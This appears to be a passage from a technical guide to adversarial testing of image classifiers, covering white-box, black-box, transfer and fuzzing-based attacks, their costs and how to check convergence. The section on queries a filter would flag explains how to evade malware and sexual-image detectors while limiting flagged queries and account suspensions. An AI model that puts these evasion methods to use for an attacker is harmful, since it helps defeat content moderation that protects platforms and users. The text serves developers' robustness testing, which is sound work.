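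$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The cat photograph scores −(2.0 − 1.0)/(2.0 − 0.1), or about −0.53, and multiplying the logits by 1,000 does not change this score. To target a chosen class t, the attack replaces the highest wrong-class logit with z_t, and replaces z₍₃₎ with the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits.

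Croce and Hein compared the three losses on 43 models trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes. Auto-PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with DLR. Across all the versions of PGD they tried, the margin loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single model and never more than 5 points better. For models trained to withstand ℓ2 changes, the choice of loss made little difference.

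### Searching for the smallest change

PGD reports whether it found a failure within ε. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the failure closest to the original input, with no budget set in advance. Carlini and Wagner do this by minimising the size of the change and a penalty for not yet reaching the target class t:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}z_i-z_t,\;-\kappa\Big)$$

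The logits z are those of the changed image x + δ. The penalty falls as the target's logit rises relative to the others, and stops falling when it exceeds the largest of them by κ. With κ = 0, any margin is enough. A larger κ produces examples that the model misclassifies more confidently, but requires a larger change to the image.

The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. In the curved example, with the margin as the penalty and c = 1, the sum is smallest at δ = 0.15, which is too small a change to cause a misclassification. With c = 2 or more, the minimum is at the boundary, δ = 0.2. The attack searches for the smallest c that works, raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success. On handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and that with c above 1 it always succeeded but produced larger changes. When c is too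 large, the first steps move quickly towards the target class, and the distance term has almost no effect on them.

This balance also explains why the choice of loss matters so much. The gradient of cross-entropy was around 2⁻²⁰ near the original image but about ½ at the nearest adversarial example, so a constant large enough to start the search is far too large by the end. With randomly chosen targets, cross-entropy produced changes about 25% larger on average than the margin loss. Two candidate losses based on differences between probabilities failed on more than half of the images.

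To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner write the new image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w, which can take any value. They use Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable, and run 10,000 steps for each of 20 values of c. They then round the result to the 256 levels of a real image file. Rounding can undo a very small change, and when it does, they adjust one pixel value at a time until the attack succeeds again.

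The attack needs modification for other norms. The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient is zero for all the others. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, describes the ℓ∞ version as lowering a threshold step by step until it can no longer find a solution. The ℓ0 version runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixels that matter least, until too few remain for the attack to succeed.

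DeepFool is much faster. It treats the model as linear at the current point, jumps to where the linear boundary would be, and repeats until the label changes. For two classes with score f, each jump is

$$r=-\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x)$$

In the linear example, this gives the exact ℓ2 answer in one jump. In the curved example, the jumps reach 0.133, 0.187 and 0.199, approaching the boundary at 0.2 without crossing it. DeepFool therefore multiplies the total change by 1.02, which here gives 0.203 and a misclassification. With more than two classes, it computes the distance to the linear boundary with each wrong class and jumps to the nearest boundary. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a software collection of attacks, notes that DeepFool has no targeted version.

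Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three jumps. On one CIFAR-10 network, it took 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop, compared with 0.18 seconds for FGSM and more than 50 seconds for Szegedy and colleagues' method. Its changes were about a fifth as long as FGSM's and slightly shorter than the slowest method's. But DeepFool stops at the first failure it reaches and has no step that moves it back towards the original image, so a closer failure may exist.

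The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) adds that pull. At each step it does the following:

1. It computes the nearest linear boundary at the current point, as DeepFool does.
2. It finds the point on that boundary nearest to the current point and the point on it nearest to the original image, keeping all pixel values valid.
3. It moves to a weighted average of those two points, slightly past the boundary. The original image's point gets at most 10% of the weight in the usual settings for small images.
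4. If the model now gives a wrong label, it records the example and moves 10% of the way back towards the original image.

The attack follows the boundary while moving closer to the original. At the end, it uses three more forward passes to look for a closer adversarial example on the line between the original and the best one found. Multiplying the logits by a constant doesn't affect FAB, because FAB divides a difference of logits by the gradient of that difference, so the constant cancels. On the network where PGD had left 90.2%, FAB left 0.3% without any adjustment.

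More recent attacks adapt the perturbation budget while they run. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) turns Auto-PGD into a minimum-norm attack this way. For each image, the attack shrinks the budget towards the smallest successful distance so far after a success and increases it after a failure, changing the step size in proportion.

### A fixed budget or the smallest change?

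A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier fail on each image. The sizes of these changes, or distances, can be used to calculate robust accuracy at any budget. Suppose one of five images is already misclassified and the attack fools the classifier on the other four with ℓ∞ changes of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05. Robust accuracy is then 60% at 4/255 (0.016) and 40% at 8/255 (0.031). The developer also learns which images are closest to failing. Each distance is only an upper limit, since a better attack might find a smaller change that works.

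The whole curve matters when two models change places along it. Scionis and colleagues compared 20 CIFAR-10 models and found that 17 of them moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking as the budget varied. Under ℓ∞, however, they observed only one pair of models that changed places beyond the usual budget.

A fixed-budget attack is the more direct choice if the specification already sets a budget. It can stop at the first failure within ε and doesn't use extra passes to shrink the perturbation. Its examples can also hold up better when the model changes slightly, because PGD keeps raising the loss inside the budget, whereas FAB returns points on or very near the decision boundary. Croce and Hein left FAB out when they tested models with random components, because a slight variation in the model is likely to undo an example that close to the boundary. Fixed-budget attacks also suit adversarial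 training, which needs many examples of a set size quickly.

Neither kind of attack always finds more failures. In the FAB experiments by Croce and Hein, both attacks used 100 starts per image on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Averaged over several models and budgets, robust accuracy under ℓ∞ was 45.5% against FAB and 46.1% against PGD. Under ℓ2 it was 35.6% against FAB and 44.9% against PGD, partly because PGD did badly on one digit network with misleading gradients. On a reduced version of ImageNet, with 10 starts each, PGD did better by about 1 point under ℓ∞ and 1.5 points under ℓ2. A developer with enough compute should run both attacks and count an image as a failure if either succeeds.

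### Settings and cost

Counting forward and backward passes measures an attack's compute more fairly than counting steps. A PGD step needs one of each, while a FAB step needs two forward passes and one backward. The table below gives the maximum number of passes each attack would use on 1,000 ten-class images. Actual counts are lower because the developer can skip images that the model already gets wrong and stop a fixed-budget attack on each image once it succeeds.

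| Attack and settings | Passes per image | Passes for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 2,000 |
| DeepFool, 3 jumps, one backward pass per class | 33 | 33,000 |
| PGD, 20 steps, 1 start | 40 | 40,000 |
| Auto-PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 200 | 200,000 |
| Auto-PGD, 100 steps, 9 target classes | 1,800 | 1.8 million |
| FAB, 100 steps, 9 target classes | about 2,700 | about 2.7 million |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 4,000 | 4 million |
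| Carlini and Wagner, 20 constants, 10,000 steps, 1 target | 400,000 | 400 million |

On hardware that processes 10,000 image passes a second, PGD with 20 steps takes 4 seconds, targeted Auto-PGD takes 3 minutes, and the full Carlini and Wagner attack takes 11 hours. Running the Carlini and Wagner attack for only 1,000 steps would cut its time by a factor of ten, and Carlini and Wagner found that this was enough to get within 5% of the best result 92% of the time.

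The running time also depends on how many budgets the developer wants to test. In the FAB paper, PGD with 100 starts took 31,900 seconds to test 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at five budgets, or about 6,400 seconds per budget. FAB with 100 starts took 12,093 seconds and covered all budgets at once. With 10 starts, it took 1,209 seconds.

A sensible first run for an image classifier is Auto-PGD with 100 steps on cross-entropy, followed by 100 steps on the targeted DLR loss against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. Croce and Hein chose these settings for AutoAttack, their package of four attacks. The two runs together take at most 2 million passes for 1,000 images. The number of passes is the same for a dataset with 1,000 classes, because the attack still targets only nine of them.

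Targeted attacks can be useful even when any wrong label counts as a failure, because the target only guides the search. An untargeted search tends to move toward whichever wrong class currently scores highest, even if no failure lies in that direction, while nine targets make it try nine directions. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet, nine targeted runs of Auto-PGD found more failures than five untargeted runs on 35 of 36 models. On one CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy fell from 48.4% to 35.9%. Some of the advantage may come from running nine attacks instead of five. On handwritten digits, the untargeted runs usually did better.

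With ordinary PGD, the developer also has to choose a step size. In their FAB experiments, Croce and Hein found that ε/10 worked best on average for ℓ∞ and ε/4 for ℓ2. The step size times the number of steps should be at least 2ε, so that a pixel that starts at one limit can reach the other. Mądry and colleagues' 40-step attack on handwritten digits did not meet this condition, because its steps of 0.01 could move a pixel by at most 0.4 in total and the permitted range was 0.6 wide.

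Once an attack takes enough steps, extra random starts are worth adding, and the developer can run them only on images where the attack has not yet succeeded. More passes do not always help. Scionis and colleagues used a program to divide a total number of passes among several attacks, and it gave some attacks only 100 or 200 out of a possible 1,000 because further steps rarely improved the result.

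### Reading the loss curve

A developer can check whether an attack has converged by plotting the loss after each step. If the loss is still rising at the last step, the attack ended too early, and the developer should increase the number of steps or the step size. After three steps of 0.01 in the curved example, for instance, the margin has fallen from 0.08 to about 0.063 and is still falling steadily, so it is too early to conclude that the attack has failed.

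A curve that jumps up and down suggests the steps are too large. With steps of 0.8, the margin in the example alternates between 0.08 and 0.24. A plot of the best loss so far would hide this, because that value can never fall. The developer should therefore plot the current loss as well. A curve that is flat from the first step usually means the gradient is zero or useless, as with the badly scaled logits. That attack has not converged either, and more steps will not help.

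The average loss over all images can also be misleading, because cross-entropy has no upper limit and can keep rising on images the model already misclassifies while the attack makes no progress on the rest. It is better to plot the loss separately for images the model still classifies correctly, next to robust accuracy at each step. For a minimum-norm attack, the equivalent plot is the smallest distance found so far, which should fall and then level off.

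The loss must level off, but this does not prove that the attack has found the worst case. Mądry and colleagues plotted 20 PGD runs from random starts around the same image. The loss rose quickly, levelled off after a few steps, and ended at similar values across runs. With 100,000 starts for each of several images, no run ended far above the others. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher loss values than PGD.

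Croce and Hein then ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on four robust models, two of them by Mądry and colleagues, trying seven fixed step sizes on 1,000 test images per model. The loss tended to level off below what Auto-PGD reached, whatever the step size. The difference in robust accuracy was often small. On the CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues, targeted Auto-PGD reduced robust accuracy to 44.3%, compared with 45.8% for the strongest attack in the original paper.

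A better check is therefore to run Auto-PGD again with twice as many steps and compare the final results. Comparing the curves partway through would be misleading, because the longer run keeps its large steps for longer and its loss rises more slowly at first. If the longer run fools the classifier on many more images, the shorter one was too weak. An attack is also too weak if robust accuracy ever rises with the budget, as it did in the chest X-ray experiments.

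## Searching with queries and substitute models

Black-box attacks do not use the target model's weights or gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a surrogate, or substitute, model and tries them on the target. The surrogate must resemble the target, but the attacker may not need to query the target before the final attempt. A score-based attack sends many altered inputs to the target and uses the returned probabilities or logits to choose the next change. A decision-based attack uses only the predicted label, which most deployed systems reveal in some form.

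### Transfer from a surrogate

Attackers can train a surrogate on data they already have. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that they can also make do with a handful of inputs and the target's own labels:

1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten images of each handwritten digit.
2. Send them to the target and record the labels.
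3. Train the surrogate on the labelled images.
4. For each image, compute how the surrogate's score for the recorded label changes with each pixel, and make a new image by moving every pixel by 0.1 according to the sign of that change.
5. Add the new images to the set and return to step 2.

The new images lie in directions where the surrogate's output changes quickly, so their labels help locate the target's decision boundaries. Generating new images from random noise did not work. The set doubles each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

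The target was a digit classifier that MetaMind, an online service, had trained automatically. The researchers could not see its internals. Starting from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, they trained a surrogate that reached only 67% accuracy. They used FGSM with ε = 0.3 to generate adversarial examples on the surrogate, and the target misclassified 78.7% of them. A surrogate that started from 150 test images reached 81.2% accuracy, and the target misclassified 84.2% of its adversarial examples.

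A mediocre surrogate can work because its gradient only needs to point roughly the same way as the target's. In the earlier linear example, with 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the most harmful pattern lowers the score by 0.96. If the attacker takes the signs of the changes from a surrogate whose weights have the same sign as the target's for 75% of the inputs, three quarters of the changes lower the score and one quarter raise it. The score therefore falls by half as much, 0.48. Even with 55% agreement, it falls by 0.096, more than five times the typical effect of a random pattern. Papernot and colleagues found that the gradients of their surrogates correlated with the target's.

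Transfer is much less reliable than a direct attack. On traffic signs at ε = 0.3, the examples fooled the surrogates more than 98% of the time but the target only 64% to 69%. In Papernot and colleagues' digit experiments at ε = 0.4, the transfer rate ranged from 43% to 76% across nine surrogate architectures, though they describe the architecture's effect as limited. The rate was highest when the surrogate had the same architecture as the target, and it fell most when they removed the convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across an image.

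Targeted examples transfer less well than untargeted ones, as Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) note in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. A targeted example works only if both models have the same wrong class in the direction of the perturbation, whereas an untargeted one only has to leave the correct class on both. An example that barely crosses the surrogate's boundary may not cross the target model's, so it helps to perturb the input further than the surrogate requires. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) lists other ways to improve transfer, including momentum, varying the input during the search, attacking several surrogates at once and reducing the curvature of the surrogate's loss.

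Developers rarely need a surrogate for their own neural network, but one can help with a model that has no useful gradient, such as a set of decision trees. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the surrogate method to any type of classifier. The developer still has to run every example through the real model. If few examples transfer, that is only weak evidence that the model is robust, because the surrogate may have been a poor match.

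### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the target returns scores, an attacker can measure its gradient without seeing the weights. The direct method is a central difference, which moves one input value up and down by a small amount h and compares the results:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{L(x+h\,e_i)-L(x-h\,e_i)}{2h}$$

Here e_i is a change of 1 in the i-th value only. For the linear classifier 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5 at the input (0.6, 0.4), raising and then lowering x₁ by h = 0.01 gives scores of 0.53 and 0.47. Their difference divided by 2h = 0.02 is 3, which is the classifier's weight on x₁.

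This takes two queries per input value. One gradient therefore takes 6,144 queries for a 32-by-32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, and 301,056 queries for a 224-by-224 image, which has 150,528. Ilyas and colleagues report that one commercial image classifier cost at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries in 2018. At that price, one gradient for the larger image would have cost about $720, and 100 steps of PGD about $72,000.

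An attack can save queries by changing many pixels together. In *DeepSearch*, which they present as a form of fuzzing (testing software by running it on many mutated inputs), Zhang, Chowdhury and Christakis (2019) treat groups of pixels as one. Their attack sets pixels to the lowest or highest permitted value, whichever brings the image closer to a wrong label. If the groups are 4-by-4 blocks in each colour, a 32-by-32 image has 192 of them, and central differences take 384 queries. In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2018) also used finite differences, with and without query reduction, and both versions made a classifier label a handwritten 7 as a 3.

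Ilyas and colleagues instead changed all the pixels at once in random patterns. They drew n patterns u of Gaussian noise, each the same size as the image, and made two queries for each pattern:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[P(x+\sigma u_i)-P(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

P is the target's probability for the class of interest, and σ sets the size of the noise. The sum gives a pattern a positive weight if it raises the probability and a negative weight if it lowers it. In the two-value example, with the score in place of P, the pattern (1, 0.5) has weight 3 − 1 = 2 and contributes (2, 1). The pattern (−0.5, 1) has weight −3.5 and contributes (1.75, −3.5). Their average, (1.875, −1.25), points in the same direction as the true gradient, (3, −2), because the two patterns have equal length and are at right angles. With far fewer patterns than pixels, the estimate is only roughly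 right.

An attack still makes more progress per query with a rough estimate of the gradient than with the exact gradient. For a linear score with 3,072 inputs, 50 patterns give a direction that changes the score about seven times as much as a typical random step of the same length, and about an eighth as much as a step along the exact gradient. The estimate takes 100 queries, while the exact gradient takes 6,144.

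Ilyas and colleagues used these estimates in PGD to attack an ImageNet classifier. Each attack targeted a randomly chosen class with ε = 0.05, and they varied how much of the classifier's output the attacker received.

| What the attacker receives | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

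In the last two cases, the classifier doesn't return a probability for the target class on the original image, so the attack starts from a picture of the target class and gradually moves it towards the original. When the classifier returns only labels, the attack also has to construct a score by adding random noise to the current image many times and counting how often the classifier still returns the target label.

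### Random search

Square Attack does not estimate a gradient at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use random search, which tries a random change and keeps it only if it helps. For an ℓ∞ budget, the attack works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, adding or subtracting ε at random in each colour of each stripe.
2. Pick a square at a random position. In each colour, choose a sign at random and set the change throughout the square to +ε or −ε.
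3. Query the model. Keep the new square if it reduces the correct class's lead over the best wrong class, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

On a 224-by-224 image, the squares start about 50 pixels wide. In a run of 10,000 queries, the attack halves their area eight times, leaving them about 3 pixels wide. The large squares make quick progress at first, like the large early steps of Auto-PGD, and the small ones refine the result.

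The shape matters because a convolutional filter covers a small square. For a given number of changed pixels, a square completely covers more filter positions than a thin rectangle or scattered pixels. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50, an ordinary ImageNet network. The attack needed 401 queries on average when it changed scattered pixels with independent signs, 153 when it changed squares with independent signs, and 73 when it changed squares with one sign per colour.

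They then ran the attack on 1,000 images and three ordinary ImageNet networks, with ε = 0.05 and counting any wrong label as a success. It failed on 0.3% of images for one network and on none for the other two. Successful attacks took an average of between 31 and 197 queries, depending on the network. For one network the median was a single query, so the initial stripes were enough for at least half of the images.

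These figures are far lower than those of Ilyas and colleagues partly because an untargeted attack is easier. The three networks also had no training against attacks. For a digit network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed 50 restarts of up to 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries per image. Robust accuracy fell to 88.25%, almost as low as the 88.13% that the best white-box attack had reached.

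### Walking along the decision boundary

When the model returns only a label, most small changes to a correctly classified image reveal nothing, because the label stays the same. Decision-based attacks therefore start with an image the model already misclassifies, often one far from the original, and move it closer to the original.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, the first such method to work on deep networks and large photographs. It starts from random noise that the model does not assign to the original image's class. At each step, it tries a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original the same. If the label is still wrong, it tries a small move towards the original and keeps the result only if the label remains wrong. It also adjusts its step sizes. Near an almost flat boundary, about half of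 the sideways moves should leave the label wrong, so the attack shortens its steps if far fewer do.

On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack used an average of 1.2 million queries per image. The Carlini and Wagner attack used 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes, and DeepFool used 44 passes in all. The Boundary Attack found smaller changes on this network than the Carlini and Wagner attack did, but slightly larger ones than DeepFool did. It used most of its queries for the final refinement, and far fewer are enough to produce changes that are already hard to see.

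The Boundary Attack learns little from a rejected move. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use rejected moves as well, to estimate which way the boundary faces. Each round of their attack has four steps:

1. Search by repeated halving along the line from the mislabelled image to the original, stopping just on the wrong-label side of the boundary.
2. Query B random points close to that position. Record φ = +1 for each wrong label and −1 for each correct one.
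3. Combine the random directions u into an estimate of the direction that leads away from the correct class:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\phi_b-\bar\phi)\,u_b$$

4. Jump in that direction, halving the length of the jump until the label is wrong. Then begin the next round.

The average φ̄ corrects for the position being slightly on one side of the boundary, which makes one label more common. The attack uses 100 random points in the first round and more in later rounds.

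The linear classifier shows how the distance shrinks. The original input, (0.6, 0.4), has the label "yes", and the attack starts from (0.6, 1), which has the label "no". The first search finds the boundary at (0.6, 0.65), a distance of 0.25 from the original. If the random points reveal the exact direction, the attack moves 0.25 that way, to about (0.39, 0.79). It then searches back towards the original and finds the boundary at about (0.53, 0.54), 0.157 from the original. Another round reduces the distance to 0.145. The smallest possible distance is 0.139.

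Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks on a CIFAR-10 network. After 1,000 queries, the median ℓ2 change was 0.56 for HopSkipJump and 2.78 for the Boundary Attack. After 20,000 queries, the medians were 0.13 and 0.27. Targeted attacks were much slower, especially on ImageNet, where HopSkipJump's median change after 20,000 queries was 10.95 with a target and 0.84 without one. Chen and colleagues suspect that the starting image can trap a targeted search in a poor region, so trying several starting images is worthwhile.

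Later attacks need even fewer queries. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions by testing them at an approximate boundary distance instead of measuring each distance exactly, and it outperformed four earlier decision-based attacks on six ImageNet models. But according to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), decision-based attacks, which see only the predicted label, still need thousands of queries, whereas strong score-based attacks can succeed with only dozens.

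### Queries or transfer?

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (November 2026) compared score-based and transfer attacks on eleven classifiers. The attacks did not limit the norm of the perturbation, and the score-based ones searched inside an image generator. The strongest transfer attack reduced average accuracy to 17.7%. With 120 queries at each active step of the generator, four of the six score-based methods reduced it further, to between 12.1% and 16.7%. With 60 queries per step, the best of the six only reached 21.3%. Transfer attacks can therefore be stronger when queries are scarce, provided the attacker has good substitute models.

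Published query counts are hard to compare because they depend on the budget, the goal and the model. *STROKE* (2026), a paper on an attack that covers small parts of an image, warns that one of its comparisons uses figures from an earlier paper whose conditions don't fully match its own. Its other comparison reruns the attacks on the same images and counts queries the same way. Tekeste and colleagues recommend stating the query limit with every black-box result, which at least shows how much effort the attacker was allowed.

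### The queries that a filter would flag

A count of total queries treats every query as equally expensive. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that this is wrong for a filter that looks for malware or banned pictures. An upload that passes the filter costs the attacker almost nothing, but one that the filter flags may lead to a suspended account. They write the cost as

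$$\text{cost}=Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where Q is a number of queries, c₀ is the base cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one.

They measured both numbers on ResNet-50, counting a query as flagged whenever the model still gave the original label. The table shows the median number of queries each attack needed to reach a median ℓ2 change of 10 or a median ℓ∞ change of 8/255. OPT, Sign-OPT and RayS are other decision-based attacks. The last column assumes that a platform restricts an account after seven violations, which was Meta's published policy at the time.

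| Attack | Norm | Total queries | Flagged queries | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | ℓ2 | 9,731 | 4,975 | 711 |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2 | 4,555 | 3,843 | 549 |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ2 | 2,873 | 1,528 | 219 |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 | 1,752 | 953 | 137 |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 | 256 |
| RayS | ℓ∞ | 328 | 244 | 35 |

RayS uses only 328 queries, but the filter would flag 74% of them. It would flag at least half of the queries from every attack in the table.

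Debenedetti and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to avoid flagged queries. Repeated halving locates the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance between the original image and one that passes the filter. It takes about ten queries, and the filter flags about half of them. The attacker can instead start from the image that passes and move towards the original in tiny steps until the filter flags a query. This takes up to 1,000 queries, but the filter flags only the last. Using coarse steps first and then fine ones takes about 63 queries, two of which are flagged.

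Such searches cut RayS's flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4 and raised its total queries by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4, which is a good trade for most attackers. The trade was much worse for ℓ2 attacks. The modified OPT attack needed 686 flagged queries, fewer than HopSkipJump's 953, but about 1.7 million queries in total. HopSkipJump is cheaper if a flagged query costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, while the modified OPT attack is slightly cheaper at 10,000 times. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from the rules of large social networks that the real ratio is between these two values.

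They also tested a commercial detector of sexual images on 200 pictures. RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, to reach a median change of 32/255. The modified version needed 311 queries, 79 of them flagged. The changes were noticeable, and the detector was much harder to evade than the research models. The researchers attribute this difficulty to the detector accepting only ordinary images with 256 levels per colour, which prevents an attack from measuring improvements smaller than 1/255.

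A platform can also look for signs of an attack in the pattern of queries it receives. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that decision-based attacks may send tens of thousands of very similar queries, which a detector that stores past queries can recognise. The modified attacks of Debenedetti and colleagues are not designed to evade such detectors. Developers who test their own model don't risk losing an account, but counting flagged queries lets them estimate how hard it would be for an outsider to repeat the attack.

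### Why developers should run a black-box search too

Developers with full access should start with gradients, which usually find failures in far fewer passes. But when the gradients are useless, a black-box search can find failures that gradient attacks miss. Andriushchenko and colleagues used ℓ2 changes of up to 2.0 to attack a digit network trained to resist ℓ∞ changes. PGD with 100 random starts left a robust accuracy of 59.8%, while a single run of the black-box Square Attack left 16.7%. Croce and Hein therefore include Square Attack in AutoAttack alongside their gradient attacks.

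Not every black-box attack offers this protection. In the same test, three other score-based attacks left robust accuracies between 80% and 96%. An estimated gradient can be as misleading as an exact one if the scores are nearly flat around the image. A defence can also make the scores unreliable on purpose. *Random Logit Scaling* proposes doing this against score-based attacks by rescaling the logits. Rescaling does not change the label, so a decision-based attack is a better test of such a model. Brendel and colleagues used the decision-based Boundary Attack to find adversarial examples on networks where FGSM had failed completely.

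A black-box search can also test the whole system. The software may decode, crop, resize and round an image before it reaches the network, and may then apply a threshold to the network's score. Since rounding to 256 levels erases any change smaller than half a level (about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1), an attack on the network alone may find failures that no user could cause. It may also miss real failures, such as those caused by a resizing step that distorts certain images. If the developer sends complete image files through the same interface as a user, every failure the search finds is a failure of the system as released.

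The same approach suits malware and tabular records. Random search needs only a way to propose a change and a way to compare results, so the developer can restrict it to edits that keep a program working or the values in a loan application possible. The squares are specific to images, so the developer has to replace them with edits suited to the data.

Query-based attacks take a modest amount of time when the model runs on the developer's own hardware. At 10,000 image passes a second, Square Attack with a limit of 10,000 queries per image takes at most 17 minutes for 1,000 images, and HopSkipJump with 25,000 queries per image takes about 42 minutes. The Boundary Attack, at 1.2 million queries per image, would take 33 hours.

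## Searching for failures a person can recognise

Gradient and query attacks on images usually return a picture with faint noise added. The picture proves that the classifier fails, but a developer can seldom tell from the noise what to fix. Other searches make changes that a person can describe, such as darkening a photograph, thinning a handwritten 6 or adding a missed payment to a customer's record. Researchers borrowed some of these searches from software testing and built others using image generators, collections of photographs or tables of customer records.

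### Comparing several models

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) wanted to test networks without paying people to label every new input. In *DeepXplore*, they ran several models trained for the same task and searched for inputs on which the models disagreed. If three models label a picture "car", and one switches to "face" when the picture is darkened, at least one of the three is probably wrong.

The search also tries to activate parts of the network that earlier tests left idle. A neuron, one of the network's computing units, counts as active when its output exceeds a threshold t. The neuron coverage of a set of test inputs T is the share of all neurons N that at least one input activates:

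$$\text{coverage}(T)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ \text{out}(n,x)>t\ \text{for some}\ x\in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that test inputs activate. If a picture of a red car activates five of a network's eight neurons, coverage is 62.5%. The idea comes from code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run. Code coverage is of little use for testing networks because, in most of the systems Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input ran all of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

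DeepXplore works as follows:

1. Take an unlabelled input that all the models put in the same class c.
2. Pick one model j at random, and one neuron n that no test has activated yet.
3. Compute the gradient of this objective with respect to the input:

$$\sum_{k\neq j}F_k(x)[c]-\lambda_1F_j(x)[c]+\lambda_2f_n(x)$$

4. Alter the gradient so that it contains only permitted changes, and take a step along it.
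5. Repeat until model j disagrees with the others, then save the input.

F_k(x)[c] is model k's probability for class c, and f_n(x) is the output of neuron n. The constant λ₁ sets the weight on changing model j's label, and λ₂ sets the weight on activating the new neuron. Without the neuron term, the search might keep finding the same fault in slightly different pictures.

Suppose the three models give "car" probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85, and the third is model j. With λ₁ = 1 and no neuron term, the objective is 0.90 + 0.80 − 0.85 = 0.85. A change that lowers the probabilities to 0.85, 0.75 and 0.40 raises the objective to 1.20. Lowering all three equally would reduce the objective, so maximising it does not favour making the picture unrecognisable to every model.

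Step 4 makes the failures easy to describe. For photographs, Pei and colleagues let the search brighten or darken every pixel by the same amount, alter one small rectangle, or add tiny black rectangles that look like dirt on a lens. For Android malware, the search could only add entries to the manifest, the file that lists, among other things, the permissions the app requests.

The tests covered 15 models and five datasets of digits, photographs, driving video, PDF files and Android apps. On a laptop, the search took about a second on average to find each failing input. One driving network correctly turned left in one picture but turned right, into a guardrail, in a slightly darker version. A developer can act on that by collecting darker footage. Retraining on the generated inputs gave up to 3% higher accuracy than retraining on the same number of random or adversarial inputs.

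Comparing models can't find a fault that they all share. A disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, so someone still has to look at the picture. The idea remains in use, and a 2026 study examines images on which robust models disagree.

### Keeping inputs that reach new states

An ordinary fuzzer keeps a collection of inputs, changes them at random, and adds a changed input to the collection if it makes the program run new code. A neural network runs almost the same code on every input, so *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) looks for new activations instead. Its fuzzer picks an input from the collection, favouring recent additions, and adds random noise to it. The fuzzer saves the noisy input as a failure if it triggers a fault the developer has specified, and adds it to the collection if its activations, often just the logits, are further than a distance L from all those already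 stored.

The cat photograph has logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. If L is 0.5, the fuzzer discards a changed picture with logits of 2.1, 1.1 and 0.1, because it is only 0.14 away. It keeps one with logits of 1.2, 1.7 and 0.4, which is 1.10 away, and can then change that picture further. A chain of small changes can reach states that one random change to the original would almost never reach.

Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with deliberately unsafe code for the cross-entropy loss. Such code can break when a probability rounds to zero, because the logarithm of zero is not finite. The classifier was 98% accurate on validation data, and no image in the dataset triggered a numerical error. The fuzzer found an image that did in each of its ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. A gradient attack would have had no gradient to follow, since there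 is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number is to an invalid one.

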